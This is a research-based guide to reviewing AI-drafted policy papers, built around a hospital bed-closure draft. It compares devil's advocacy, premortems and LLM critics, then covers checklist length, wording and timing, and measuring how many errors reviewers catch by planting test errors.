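In devil's advocacy, the leader appoints one person to attack the plan. The author presents it, the critic looks for weak assumptions, missing evidence and bad logic, and the author then defends the plan or revises it. The critic doesn't have to propose a better plan.

In dialectical inquiry, a method developed by Mason and Mitroff, the opposing group has to produce its own plan. One group sets out its proposal and the assumptions behind it. A second group starts from the opposite assumptions and builds the best plan it can on them. The hospital draft is based on the assumption that the new clinics will keep absorbing patients, so the second group might assume that the clinics are already full and propose keeping the beds. In the version the training company Skills Converged teaches in *Brainstorming Exercise Dialectic Inquiry*, the two groups argue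 their cases before a third, and then everyone draws conclusions together.

In a premortem, the whole team looks for reasons a plan could fail, rather than splitting into opposing sides. Klein (2007) presented the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* as a way to make it safe for people with doubts to speak up. The leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each member, working alone, writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally leave out to be polite. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan.

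In *The premortem*, Collins retells one of Klein's examples. A team was developing algorithms for military planners, and a member who had been silent until then pointed out that the software wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it. The example shows how a premortem can bring out things people have kept to themselves, but Klein invented the method and would naturally choose cases where it worked.

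### Better plans, less contented groups

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with ordinary discussion aimed at consensus, using groups of business students who had to recommend a company strategy. Both methods led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more ready to accept their group's decision.

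An office that cared only about the quality of the recommendation would therefore arrange an argument against the draft, but it might then have trouble getting people to carry out the recommendation.

Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis also found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that in earlier studies both techniques beat "expert-based" approaches, in which people rely on an expert's advice and nobody argues against it. The deputy director is in much the same position when she reads an AI draft alone.

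It is less clear which technique is better. In the 1986 experiment, dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) found the reverse in 25 groups working on a complex planning task, although the groups with a devil's advocate took longer to produce their plans. *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy* (Schweiger and Finger, 1984) had already warned that the tasks in earlier comparisons might have biased the results. Cosier suggests that groups may get the benefits of questioning a plan's assumptions without writing a rival plan. If so, devil's advocacy is the better choice for an office with little time, because one person can prepare a critique, whereas a credible second plan for the region's hospitals might take weeks.

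### People who mean it

Appointed critics may not believe their own objections, and everyone else in the group knows this. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this matters.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered a compensation case and learned that two others shared their preference for a low award. In some conditions, another person, B, argued for a high award. Participants heard either that this was B's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were preprogrammed and identical either way, so any difference in the response had to come from what participants believed about B.

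In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers say that the devil's advocate in their earlier comparison mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. In a new experiment, they counted and rated the solutions people came up with, comparing a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that one advocate agreed with the assigned position and that another disagreed with it, but didn't know what the third really thought. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. Even a critic who believed the argument was apparently less effective once people saw the criticism as a role.

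In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that a person who truly disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, whereas nobody can really argue with someone who is only pretending to disagree. She adds that a lone challenger can free others to think for themselves, even when that person is wrong.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested the same question on 201 employees and managers. They formed groups of three in which either everyone already preferred the same option or one person preferred a different one. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to keep groups from searching mainly for information that supported their favourite option, partly because it made them less confident.

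That experiment measured how groups searched for information, not whether they decided correctly. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, reports a later experiment in which there was a right answer. The researchers gave 135 three-person groups a choice among four job candidates and divided the facts among the members, so that nobody could identify the best candidate without the others' information. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed at the start found the best candidate more often, even when none of them had initially favoured that person.

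Appointed critics did better than consensus and unchallenged advice, but these results suggest that it is worth looking for someone who already disagrees. If three analysts have separately estimated how likely it is that the clinics caused the fall in admissions, the deputy director should ask the one who answered 10% what they think is wrong with the draft, without mentioning devil's advocacy.

### How 30% more reasons became 30% more accuracy

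The best-known statistic about premortems comes from a narrower experiment. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) asked some people to explain why an event might happen, and others to explain it as though it had certainly happened. According to Collins, the people who treated the event as certain gave about 30% more reasons. The experiment did not assess the quality of those reasons.

In his 2007 article, Klein wrote that imagining an event has already occurred improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". The experiment counted the reasons people gave and provides no basis for the word "correctly". The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* makes a larger error by saying the same study showed that people who imagine an event has occurred have a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes.

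The difference matters to anyone choosing a review protocol. Suppose a team lists ten reasons why the hospital plan might fail, and four of them are real weaknesses. A 30% increase gives thirteen reasons. The 1989 result is consistent with all three additions being real, which would raise the number of weaknesses found from four to seven, and with none being real, which would only give the team three more false alarms to rule out.

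### What premortems change

Most later tests measured confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. Collins reports that students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons, or only cons. When they went on to suggest solutions, their confidence also recovered the most.

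In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who considered a university's plan to make everyone change their email password within five days after a possible security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing a premortem alone and doing it in a group, but it was too small to rule one out.

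Losing confidence in a plan is an improvement only if the plan is bad. In both experiments everyone judged a single plan, so the results can't show whether a premortem lowers confidence more in weak plans than in strong ones. If it lowers confidence equally in both, it makes people more suspicious without helping them tell weak plans from strong ones. The rebound in confidence is also questionable, because students felt better about the plan once they had written down some fixes, whether or not the fixes would have worked.

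In *Problems with Premortems* (2021), Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer ran a pilot and three experiments in which a total of 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set a health goal or solved anagrams. Premortems again reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people tended to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and they were no more likely to act to improve their results, for instance by doing research or changing a prediction.

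These were individuals thinking about their own performance, so a team reviewing someone else's document may behave differently. Still, the same thing could happen with the hospital plan. Reviewers might say that there was a severe flu season or that the minister changed her mind. Both are plausible reasons for failure, but neither helps the analyst correct the draft. The deputy director could ask a narrower question instead: "The plan has failed because something in this document was wrong. Which sentence was it?"

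The most useful evidence comes from an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which Collins describes in detail. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either premortems or brainstorming. Each team then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real project in which some serious risks had been missed. Senior academics who didn't know which technique a team had used scored each risk for creativity and plausibility, and each proposed change to the plan for creativity and usefulness.

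The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both counts, proposed better changes and were better at finding the risks that the real project had missed. That last measure is close to a detection rate, because the experts knew which risks there were to find. However, the 101 participants formed only about 20 teams, all the teams worked on the same scenario, and brainstorming is a weak comparison for a method designed to find faults. A team with a good list of past torpedo failures might have done as well as the premortem teams.

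*Improving Planning* (Peabody, 2017) examined what happened when people carried out their plans. Teams drawn from 52 army cadets completed six short field exercises, three with a premortem and three with the standard military method of evaluating a plan. They committed fewer fouls and were less prone to fixation after a premortem. This is encouraging, but the cadets were planning physical tasks that they were about to perform themselves, while an approver reviews a plan that other people will carry out over several years.

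There is therefore good evidence that premortems lower confidence, some evidence that they help experienced teams find real risks, and no evidence here that they help an approver tell a sound analysis from a faulty one.

### An AI system as the critic

An AI system can play devil's advocate without losing friends or damaging a career, and it can produce objections in seconds. But people may take the role less seriously when they know the critic has no stake in the outcome.

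Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested four versions of a GPT-3.5 critic on 120 small groups. The groups had to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with advice from a separate prediction model that was often wrong. The critic argued against either the model's advice or the majority's opinion, and it either raised three objections at the start or kept replying throughout the discussion.

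Only the version that kept arguing against the model's advice made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no critic. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269), which is at most about 7 percentage points for right-or-wrong decisions like these. Because the study tested four versions on several outcomes, one barely significant result could easily be luck.

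The critic was meant to stop groups from following incorrect advice, but no version significantly changed how often they did. Groups facing the most effective version also rated their own performance lowest, which resembles the discontent in the 1986 experiment. Some participants got tired of the critic repeating itself, and one wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own". Current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5 and may argue better, but that won't help if people have stopped reading the critic's arguments.

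In a recent trial, a newer model had a larger effect. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 three-person groups a hiring problem with the facts divided among the members. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and stepped in when it judged this would help. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to contribute or argue for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It had no information about the candidates' ratings or which one was best. With this help, 56.5% of groups chose the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without it.

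It is impossible to tell how much of that improvement came from the devil's advocacy, because the same groups also got summaries and nudges. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with AI help were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may therefore reflect better agreement among people who would otherwise have split, even though the devil's advocate was meant to disrupt agreement.

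A related approach has two AI systems argue opposite sides, much as in dialectical inquiry. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they read a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they consulted a single AI adviser. An approver who asks one chatbot whether the draft is sound may learn less than one who reads the best case for each side. However, the claims in the study had known answers, so the result may not hold for a forecast of hospital savings, which has none.

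### Do people discount it?

In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formed 24 groups, each with three people playing seniors and one playing a junior who preferred a different option. Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. The final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

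Juniors were more satisfied when the AI raised its own counterarguments, perhaps because they no longer felt alone. In another condition, they could also privately send the AI their objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. This was meant to protect them, but their average rating of how safe they felt to speak fell from 4.25 to 3.17 on a seven-point scale, and some were discouraged to see the seniors dismiss their ideas. An office that wants to hear an analyst's doubts should be wary of using an AI to relay them.

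In other settings, labelling an argument as AI-written makes little difference to its effect. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found this for messages about US policy proposals. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) found that a bot that added missing arguments had about the same effect on the number of different arguments participants made, whether or not they knew it was an AI. But participants in *Label Over Logic* (2026) ranked humans above AI as their preferred source of comments on an argument.

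What people say about AI arguments may therefore be a poor guide to how the arguments affect them. The settings also differ, since a stranger reading about a policy online loses nothing by changing their mind, while a senior official who gives way to a chatbot does so in front of a junior colleague. Lee and colleagues also set tasks that had no right answer, so the seniors weren't necessarily wrong to ignore the AI.

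### The approver's choices

The deputy director first has to decide who will argue against the draft. The best choice is a colleague who already doubts the recommendation and knows enough about hospitals to have good reasons. If everybody agrees with it, she can appoint a critic or ask an AI system for the strongest case against the draft. An AI system can produce objections quickly, but checking them takes time, and if the same system wrote the draft, it may miss the same problems again. She should treat its objections as leads for a person to follow up.

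The deputy director also has to decide whether the critic's objections can change the paper. If the minister's office expects it in ninety minutes and nobody will ask for a delay, even a very strong objection will change only a sentence or two. The Alliance for Decision Education advises holding a premortem soon after a project takes shape, because people close to a deadline tend to avoid hard truths. Here, that means holding it before the analyst has settled on closing beds. The deputy director can also say beforehand what would stop her from signing, such as a credible argument that the clinics can't cope in winter.

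She could require the analyst to answer each serious objection in writing so that it isn't forgotten, either by changing the draft or by explaining, with evidence, why it should stand. The critic should then judge whether the answer is adequate, since authors usually think their own replies are. None of the experiments above isolates the effect of a written reply, but authors in the peer-review trials left many requests only partly met, and a written reply at least makes that visible.

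A written record also has drawbacks. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing about premortems in government, warn that the results, or even the fact that one took place, may leak to the press or Congress and reduce support for the policy. They also warn that participants may use the exercise to weaken or delay a plan in a futile attempt to remove every risk. They held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, and wrote nothing down. That may encourage frankness, but without a record nobody can check whether the author dealt with the objections. A compromise is to keep the discussion private and record only the objections that need an answer, without naming who raised them.

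An hour-long premortem with five people takes five working hours, and few documents justify that. A proposal to close hospital beds probably does, because the decision is expensive, hard to reverse and dependent on a forecast that nobody can verify by looking it up. For a routine update on last quarter's admissions, those five hours would be better spent checking the figures.

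## Choosing the length, wording and timing of a checklist

Most documents will never get a premortem. Their main safeguard is a checklist, and somebody has to decide what goes on it, how to word it and when people must use it. Much of the usual advice on these choices is expert opinion, but software engineers have tested some of it. In a software inspection, several people check a colleague's specification or program for errors before anyone builds on it, which puts them in much the same position as the deputy director.

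### Which errors to include

A broad checklist covers more of the errors that could occur, but a narrow one leaves time to look for each kind properly. *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) tested the two approaches on 48 graduate students. *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter and Votta) repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers.

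Teams of three inspected two specifications, one for a system that monitors water levels and one for a car's cruise control. The first had 24 pages and 42 known errors, and the second had 31 pages and 26 known errors. None of the errors had been planted. Each person had two hours to read a document alone, and the team then met to combine their findings. Some teams had only a description of the types of error to look for. Others also had a checklist, the same for all three members, with questions taken from industry. In the remaining teams, each member followed a different "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of error, such as missing functions.

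| Average share of errors a team found | No list | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

The checklist didn't help either group, and the professionals did significantly worse with it than without it. The scenario teams found the most errors, although Porter and Votta estimate that the three scenarios together covered only about half the errors the checklist did. Reviewers therefore found more errors by reading thoroughly for a few kinds than by searching generally for many.

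Only six professional teams took part, so each of their percentages is an average of two inspections. The researchers also didn't measure false alarms, so we can't tell whether the scenarios helped people distinguish real problems from false ones or just made them report more.

The designer of a narrow checklist still has to choose which errors to include. The usual advice is to start from the organisation's own past mistakes. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999) point out in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* that reviewers then overlook kinds of error that nobody has caught before. A list borrowed from another organisation has the same drawback, because it reflects that organisation's past mistakes. The deputy director's office could start with the errors that have changed a recommendation, and reserve some reading time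 for problems that aren't on the list.

### How many items

Recommendations about checklist length are mostly expert opinion. Laitenberger and colleagues kept their checklist to 27 questions because published advice was to fit it on one page, but the one-page limit is convenient rather than tested.

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested checklists of different lengths, but its reviewers were AI systems. Eight language models judged other models' answers with and without checklists, either picking the better of two answers or scoring single answers from 1 to 5. GPT-4o wrote the checklists, including some with half as many items as the standard list and some with one and a half times as many. No length was consistently best.

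Using a checklist at all also had mixed effects. When choosing between two answers, six of the eight models agreed least with human judges if they had no checklist. But when scoring single answers, several models did worse with some checklists than with none. Human reviewers get tired and have deadlines, so they may be more sensitive to checklist length than models are.

For a person, the time available is a more practical limit. If the deputy director needs forty of her ninety minutes to read the most important parts of the draft, she has fifty left for the checklist, enough for ten items at five minutes each. Her present form has twelve items, each of which she can tick in ten seconds. A designer can time a colleague doing each item properly, then cut the list until it fits.

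### General or specific wording

An item such as "Are all sources accurate?" doesn't tell the reader what to do, although it suits any document and never goes out of date. Laitenberger and colleagues likewise complain that software checklists often have too many questions and rarely explain how to answer them, though their own checklist included a similar question, "Are the types of variables correct?"

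They compared that list with more specific instructions in three rounds of training for 60 developers at the German company Bosch Telecom. Each developer inspected one piece of code with the checklist and another with a method called perspective-based reading, in which two people read the same code for different purposes. One wrote down what each function does and compared this with the specification. The other, acting as a tester, wrote test cases and worked out by hand what the code would do with them.

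Two-person teams found between 58% and 78% of the errors on average, depending on the round and the method. They did better with the specific instructions in all three rounds, by roughly 9 to 15 percentage points, though the smallest difference could easily be due to chance. People took longer with the specific instructions in two rounds and less time in the third, but they spent less time per error found in every round.

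However, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, used the original researchers' materials and found no advantage for scenarios. Laitenberger and colleagues mention a second student experiment with the same result. They report that participants in both experiments lacked experience of the subject and had too many new things to learn at once. A meta-analysis of five experiments still favoured scenarios, but the estimate was very uncertain.

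Pointing reviewers to the right kind of error isn't enough either. In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) gave some developers an 18-item list with at least one item related to each error in the code. Those developers found only 9.7% of the errors, compared with 7.0% for developers without a list. Most participants had little code review experience, and many had already worked more than eight hours that day. The paediatricians with the ECG list may have had the same difficulty.

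On balance, the experiments support giving readers specific instructions rather than general questions, provided they understand the subject and have had time to learn the method.

### A tick or a piece of evidence

A written record takes longer to produce than a yes-or-no answer and is harder to count, but another person can check it. At Bosch, readers who followed the specific instructions handed in their test cases and descriptions, so the researchers could confirm that they had used the method. Readers who used the checklist produced no such record. The experiment doesn't show how much the written work helped readers find errors, because it was introduced together with the other changes. The *PLOS ONE* trial suggests that a record does little good if nobody looks at it.

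"Are all sources accurate?" is a poor yes-or-no item for other reasons as well. "All" could mean hundreds of claims. "Accurate" could mean that the source exists, that it contains what the draft attributes to it, or that what it contains is true. An honest reviewer could rarely answer yes to all three. A better item would be:

> Take the three figures that matter most to the recommendation, and three others that a colleague has picked at random. Open the source cited for each. Copy the figure from the source onto this form, with its page, unit and year, before looking back at the draft. If you can't find a figure, or it differs by more than rounding, stop and return the draft to the analyst. If all six match, go on to the next item.

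| Change | What it is meant to do |
|---|---|
| **Sample:** three key figures and three random ones | Make the job feasible, put effort where an error would change the decision, and keep the analyst from knowing which other figures somebody will check |
| **Action:** open the source and find the figure | Replace a general impression of accuracy with a step that the reviewer either has or hasn't done |
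| **Record:** copy the figure, page, unit and year first | Let somebody else repeat the check, and make the reviewer read the source's number before the draft's number can influence her |
| **Stopping rule:** return the draft at the first failure, or move on after six matches | Prevent the reviewer from correcting one figure and signing the rest, and limit the check to about half an hour |

The third change guards against reviewers seeing the value they expect instead of the one actually there, as pilots sometimes do. It also catches a common mismatch, in which the number is right but refers to a different year.

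Nobody has tested this wording. Under the stopping rule, a trivial slip in an annex will send back a draft whose main figures are sound. If this happens too often, an office could return the draft only for an error in the three key figures, and for an error in an annex have the analyst check the rest of that annex. Passing this item doesn't show that a source is right or that the draft includes every cost it should, and six matches are weak evidence about hundreds of other claims.

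### When the list interrupts the work

A single checklist at the end interrupts people only once and covers the version they are about to release. Checks along the way catch problems while there is still time to fix them, but later edits can undo the fixes. The evidence comes mainly from field studies. Surgical teams often skip the sign-out, which isn't tied to a definite event, and some requests from peer reviewers came too late.

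An office could therefore split the list. The analyst would confirm that the savings estimate has a source before writing a recommendation that depends on it. The deputy director would check the six figures after the last edit, using the start of her review as the cue.

Software can also control the pace by preventing the reviewer from continuing until they have dealt with each item. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues tested this by giving a third group a guided version of the 18-item list. It took them through the code piece by piece, highlighted the relevant part, showed only the items that applied to it and required them to mark each one as checked.

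| Average share of errors found | No list | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change (3 errors) | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| Large change A (9 errors) | 9% | 7% | 6% |
| Large change B (10 errors) | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| All three | 7.0% | 9.7% | 7.3% |

The guided list did best on the small task, and the ordinary list did best on one of the large ones. Most of the differences between the groups were well within chance, though, and the results were so low that there was little for any list to improve. Wurzel Gonçalves suggests in Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, that the guided list gets in the way of people's own approach in a complex task, which is plausible. The difference in time was clearer. People with the guided list took an average of 82 minutes over the three tasks, compared with 51 for those without a list, although a few slow reviewers account for much of the gap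 (the medians were 53 and 42).

Another option is to use the list only when there are signs of trouble. Furuhashi and colleagues had each language model judge the same answers ten times, then applied a checklist only where its verdicts differed. This made a significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of model and checklist when the models chose between two answers, but in none when they scored single answers. An office could similarly use a longer list only when two analysts disagree about a draft, but it would miss the errors on which both agree.

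### Who reads and who answers

Having one person read the items and another answer, as pilots do, suits a few critical items that anyone can verify at a glance. Laitenberger and colleagues point out that when every reviewer of a long document gets the same full list, each reviewer has to check everything and can easily get swamped in detail.

Both the scenarios and perspective-based reading gave each reader a separate job, so the gains could have come from the division of labour or from the detailed instructions. In *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, Lanubile and Calefato (2004) separated these effects by having 43 graduate students use either step-by-step scenarios or checklists, each written for one perspective. They found no evidence that the step-by-step guidance improved detection or speed, and the students accepted the focused checklists more readily. This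 suggests that a short list for each reader may achieve most of what a detailed procedure does, though a study of this size could have missed a modest difference.

The deputy director could ask a colleague in finance to check the savings figures and a hospital planner to check the winter capacity, each with four or five questions. They should send her their findings in writing instead of relying on a meeting to find errors. In Porter and Votta's experiment with professionals, teams found an extra 5.0% of the errors in meetings but dropped 6.7% that somebody had already found alone. Porter and Votta suggest that people forgot some of these or let colleagues talk them out of others. Lanubile and Visaggio also found no net gain from meetings. A meeting can still help settle which findings are real, as long as somebody keeps the original notes.

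### Adapting the list to the office

A standard checklist makes it possible to compare offices and stops managers from quietly deleting awkward questions, but a local one fits the work better. The case for local checklists rests mainly on expert opinion from medicine, where hospitals adopted checklists from aviation and often benefited less than they had hoped.

Clay-Williams and Colligan (2015), in *Back to basics*, explain that pilots use checklists as part of a larger system of standard procedures and training, so a hospital that copies only the list leaves out much of what makes it work. Catchpole and Russ (2015), in *The problem with checklists*, argue that a checklist is a complex intervention despite looking simple, and that its success depends on people's skills and the setting as well as its design. Burian, Clebone and colleagues (2018), in *More Than a Tick Box*, add that medical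 checklists often duplicate other checks or fit badly into the workflow, and that an operating theatre and a shift handover need different designs.

The same problems can arise when a department copies a checklist from a hospital or another department. If the finance team already recalculates every total, a "totals checked" item for the deputy director gives her another box to tick but adds no protection, unless she has reason to doubt the team's work. A reasonable compromise is to give every office a few common items, let each office write the rest, and require it to state a reason for removing any common item.

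Testing a checklist's wording takes little effort. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues had three experienced developers review their list, revised it, and repeated this with three others. Such a test can expose confusing items, but as their results show, it doesn't guarantee that the list will help people find errors.

### Retiring dead items

Organisations add an item after each embarrassing mistake and seldom remove one. Burian and colleagues propose five stages for a checklist's life, the last of which includes "possible retirement". Every item takes time from the others, but one that rarely catches anything may still be worth keeping if the error it checks for would be disastrous.

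Reading through a checklist is a poor way to find its unhelpful items. Furuhashi and colleagues took checklists that had made a small model agree less with human judges and removed items one at a time. About 40% of the items had reduced agreement, most of them only slightly. When the researchers examined a sample of these items by hand, they considered more than 85% usable. An item that misleads a language model may not mislead a person, and the human scores were themselves inconsistent, but the result is a reason to judge items by their effect in use.

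The office could count the errors each item uncovers. A count of zero may mean that the error has stopped occurring, or that reviewers are ticking the item without checking. The written records help to show which. If they show that reviewers opened the sources for a year and found nothing wrong, the item is a candidate for removal or occasional use. If they show no sign of a check, the office should first rewrite the item or find out why people skip it. People no longer need to do checks that software can do reliably, such as adding up a table.

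Someone should keep a record of the items dropped from the checklist and why, and review it whenever the office changes its AI model. A new model may make a mistake that the old one had stopped making.

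## Measuring what reviewers catch by planting errors

A count of the errors reviewers find with a checklist doesn't show how many they missed. If the deputy director's office found eleven errors last year, those could be nearly all the errors in its drafts or only one in five. The office can estimate the share its reviewers catch by planting errors in its own drafts and counting how many they find.

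### Preparing the draft

The organiser, a colleague who takes no part in the review, first lists the kinds of error that matter. The list can start with errors found after earlier drafts were signed and errors typical of AI text. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, listed 62 kinds of error for psychology papers before writing 100 errors to test AI reviewers.

The organiser then writes errors of each kind. In the hospital draft, they might look like this:

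| Kind of error (invented examples) | Original draft | Test copy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | The summary and the finance annex both give savings of 41 million a year | The summary gives 47 million |
| Overstated source | The survey suggests that some patients used a clinic instead of a hospital | The survey proves that most patients did |
| Contradiction | The beds close after winter, as the timetable shows | The beds close before winter, but the timetable is unchanged |
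| Missing content | A sentence warns that the savings leave out the cost of treating displaced patients elsewhere | The sentence is gone |

Planted errors that are too obvious make every reviewer look good. Litvak discarded a first set because the AI systems found them too easily, and made the next ones harder partly by deleting text. An error can also be impossible to find, so Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, left evidence against each planted error elsewhere in the paper. Here, the annex and the timetable provide that evidence. The missing warning is harder to find, because the reader has to realise that displaced patients cost money. A second colleague should confirm that a careful reviewer could find each error with the documents she normally has.

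Planting many errors in one draft also makes it unlike a normal draft. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) wrote up to 12 errors for each paper, ranging from subtle to blatant, and spread them over three copies so that no copy had more than four. An office that wants to plant twenty errors could likewise spread them over five drafts.

The organiser records each error in a key, with its page, the original wording, the altered wording and what a reviewer must write for the error to count as found. Alharbi required reviewers to identify where the error was and what was wrong. "Check the savings" would fail that test, while "the summary has 47 million but the annex has 41" would pass. Writing the rule beforehand stops the scorer from being generous.

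The reviewer should work as she usually does, with the same form and the same ninety minutes, except that she should continue after finding an error. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, suspected that some reviewers stopped once they had found enough to reject a paper. Returning a draft at the first failure makes sense in ordinary work, but in a test it would hide how many errors the reviewer could have found.

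Two people should then score each review independently, without knowing which protocol the reviewer followed. In the trial by Schroter and colleagues, pairs of raters agreed much more closely on the number of errors found (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on the overall quality of a review (0.65).

False alarms take more work to measure than hits. A flag that isn't in the key may point to a real but unknown error, so somebody has to check it. To get a false-alarm rate, the organiser needs a set of statements, say fifty, that a colleague has already verified. The organiser then counts how many of them the reviewer flags. The office can calculate d′ from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

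### Consent and safety

The worst outcome of such a test would be a minister announcing the planted figure of 47 million in savings. To prevent this, the organiser should plant errors only in a copy that the office's system blocks anyone from signing or sending out. The released version should come from the original, never from a cleaned-up test copy. If the reviewer finds real errors, the analyst corrects them in the original one at a time. Two people should hold the key to the planted errors, in case one is away, and either should be able to stop the release. Before the document goes out, one of them compares it with the original and checks every passage in the key. They also delete the test copies and show the reviewer what was false, so that she doesn't quote it later.

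The people involved should agree to the test. Schroter and colleagues recruited reviewers who consented, told them the papers were part of a study, and got approval from an ethics committee. For *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, the researchers asked the journal and the original authors before planting ten errors in each of five articles.

Reviewers may catch more errors when they know they are being tested (the Hawthorne effect). In *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers* (Godlee, Gale and Martyn, 1998), one of the five groups of reviewers did not know they were in a study. That group did about as well as the others, but with roughly 44 reports per group, the study could have missed a small difference.

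An office can get most of the benefit of surprise without keeping the test secret. It could announce that some drafts in the coming months will contain planted errors, get everyone's agreement, and not say which ones. Reviewers should report every error they find, since otherwise someone may leave a real error unreported, assuming it is part of the test. As in airline safety audits, results should be reported for the whole group and not lead to punishment. Analysts also need to know that nobody will blame them for errors planted in their drafts.

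### How many errors peer reviewers find

Medical journals have run the largest tests of this kind on people. Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, sent a fictitious trial report with ten major errors to the reviewers of an emergency-medicine journal. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors on average, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Those who recommended rejection had found 39% of the major errors, compared with 17% for the few who recommended acceptance.

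Callaham and colleagues found in *JAMA* that reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws in a fictitious manuscript as poorly rated reviewers did. But how often reviewers recommended acceptance was a poor guide to their ability to find flaws. Counting the drafts that an approver sends back is therefore no substitute for a test with planted errors.

Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a real paper, with its authors' permission. The 221 reviewers who replied commented on an average of two, and none commented on more than five, according to the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997). Neither hiding the authors' names nor making reviewers sign their reports made a reliable difference. The two groups that signed averaged 1.7 and 1.8 weaknesses, compared with 2.1 and 1.9 for the two that didn't. An approver's signature carries more responsibility than a reviewer's,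 but these results give no reason to expect that approvers will find more errors if they have to sign.

Schroter and colleagues ran a larger trial. They put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials. About 600 *BMJ* reviewers agreed to take part. After everyone had reviewed the first paper, one group attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-taught package by post, and a control group got no training.

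*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. They most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject the paper. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the context of the study.

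| Average number of the nine major errors found | No training | Self-taught package | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper, two to three months after training | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.96 |
| Third paper, about six months later | 2.71 | 3.37 | 3.18 |

Training helped reviewers find almost one more error in the second paper, raising the share of errors they caught from 24% to about 34%. The 95% confidence interval for the self-taught package was 0.65 to 1.37 more errors. On the third paper, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment. The trained reviewers found slightly more errors than before, but the control group improved more, perhaps through practice or because the third paper's errors were easier. The smaller difference therefore doesn't prove that the trained reviewers forgot what they had learned.

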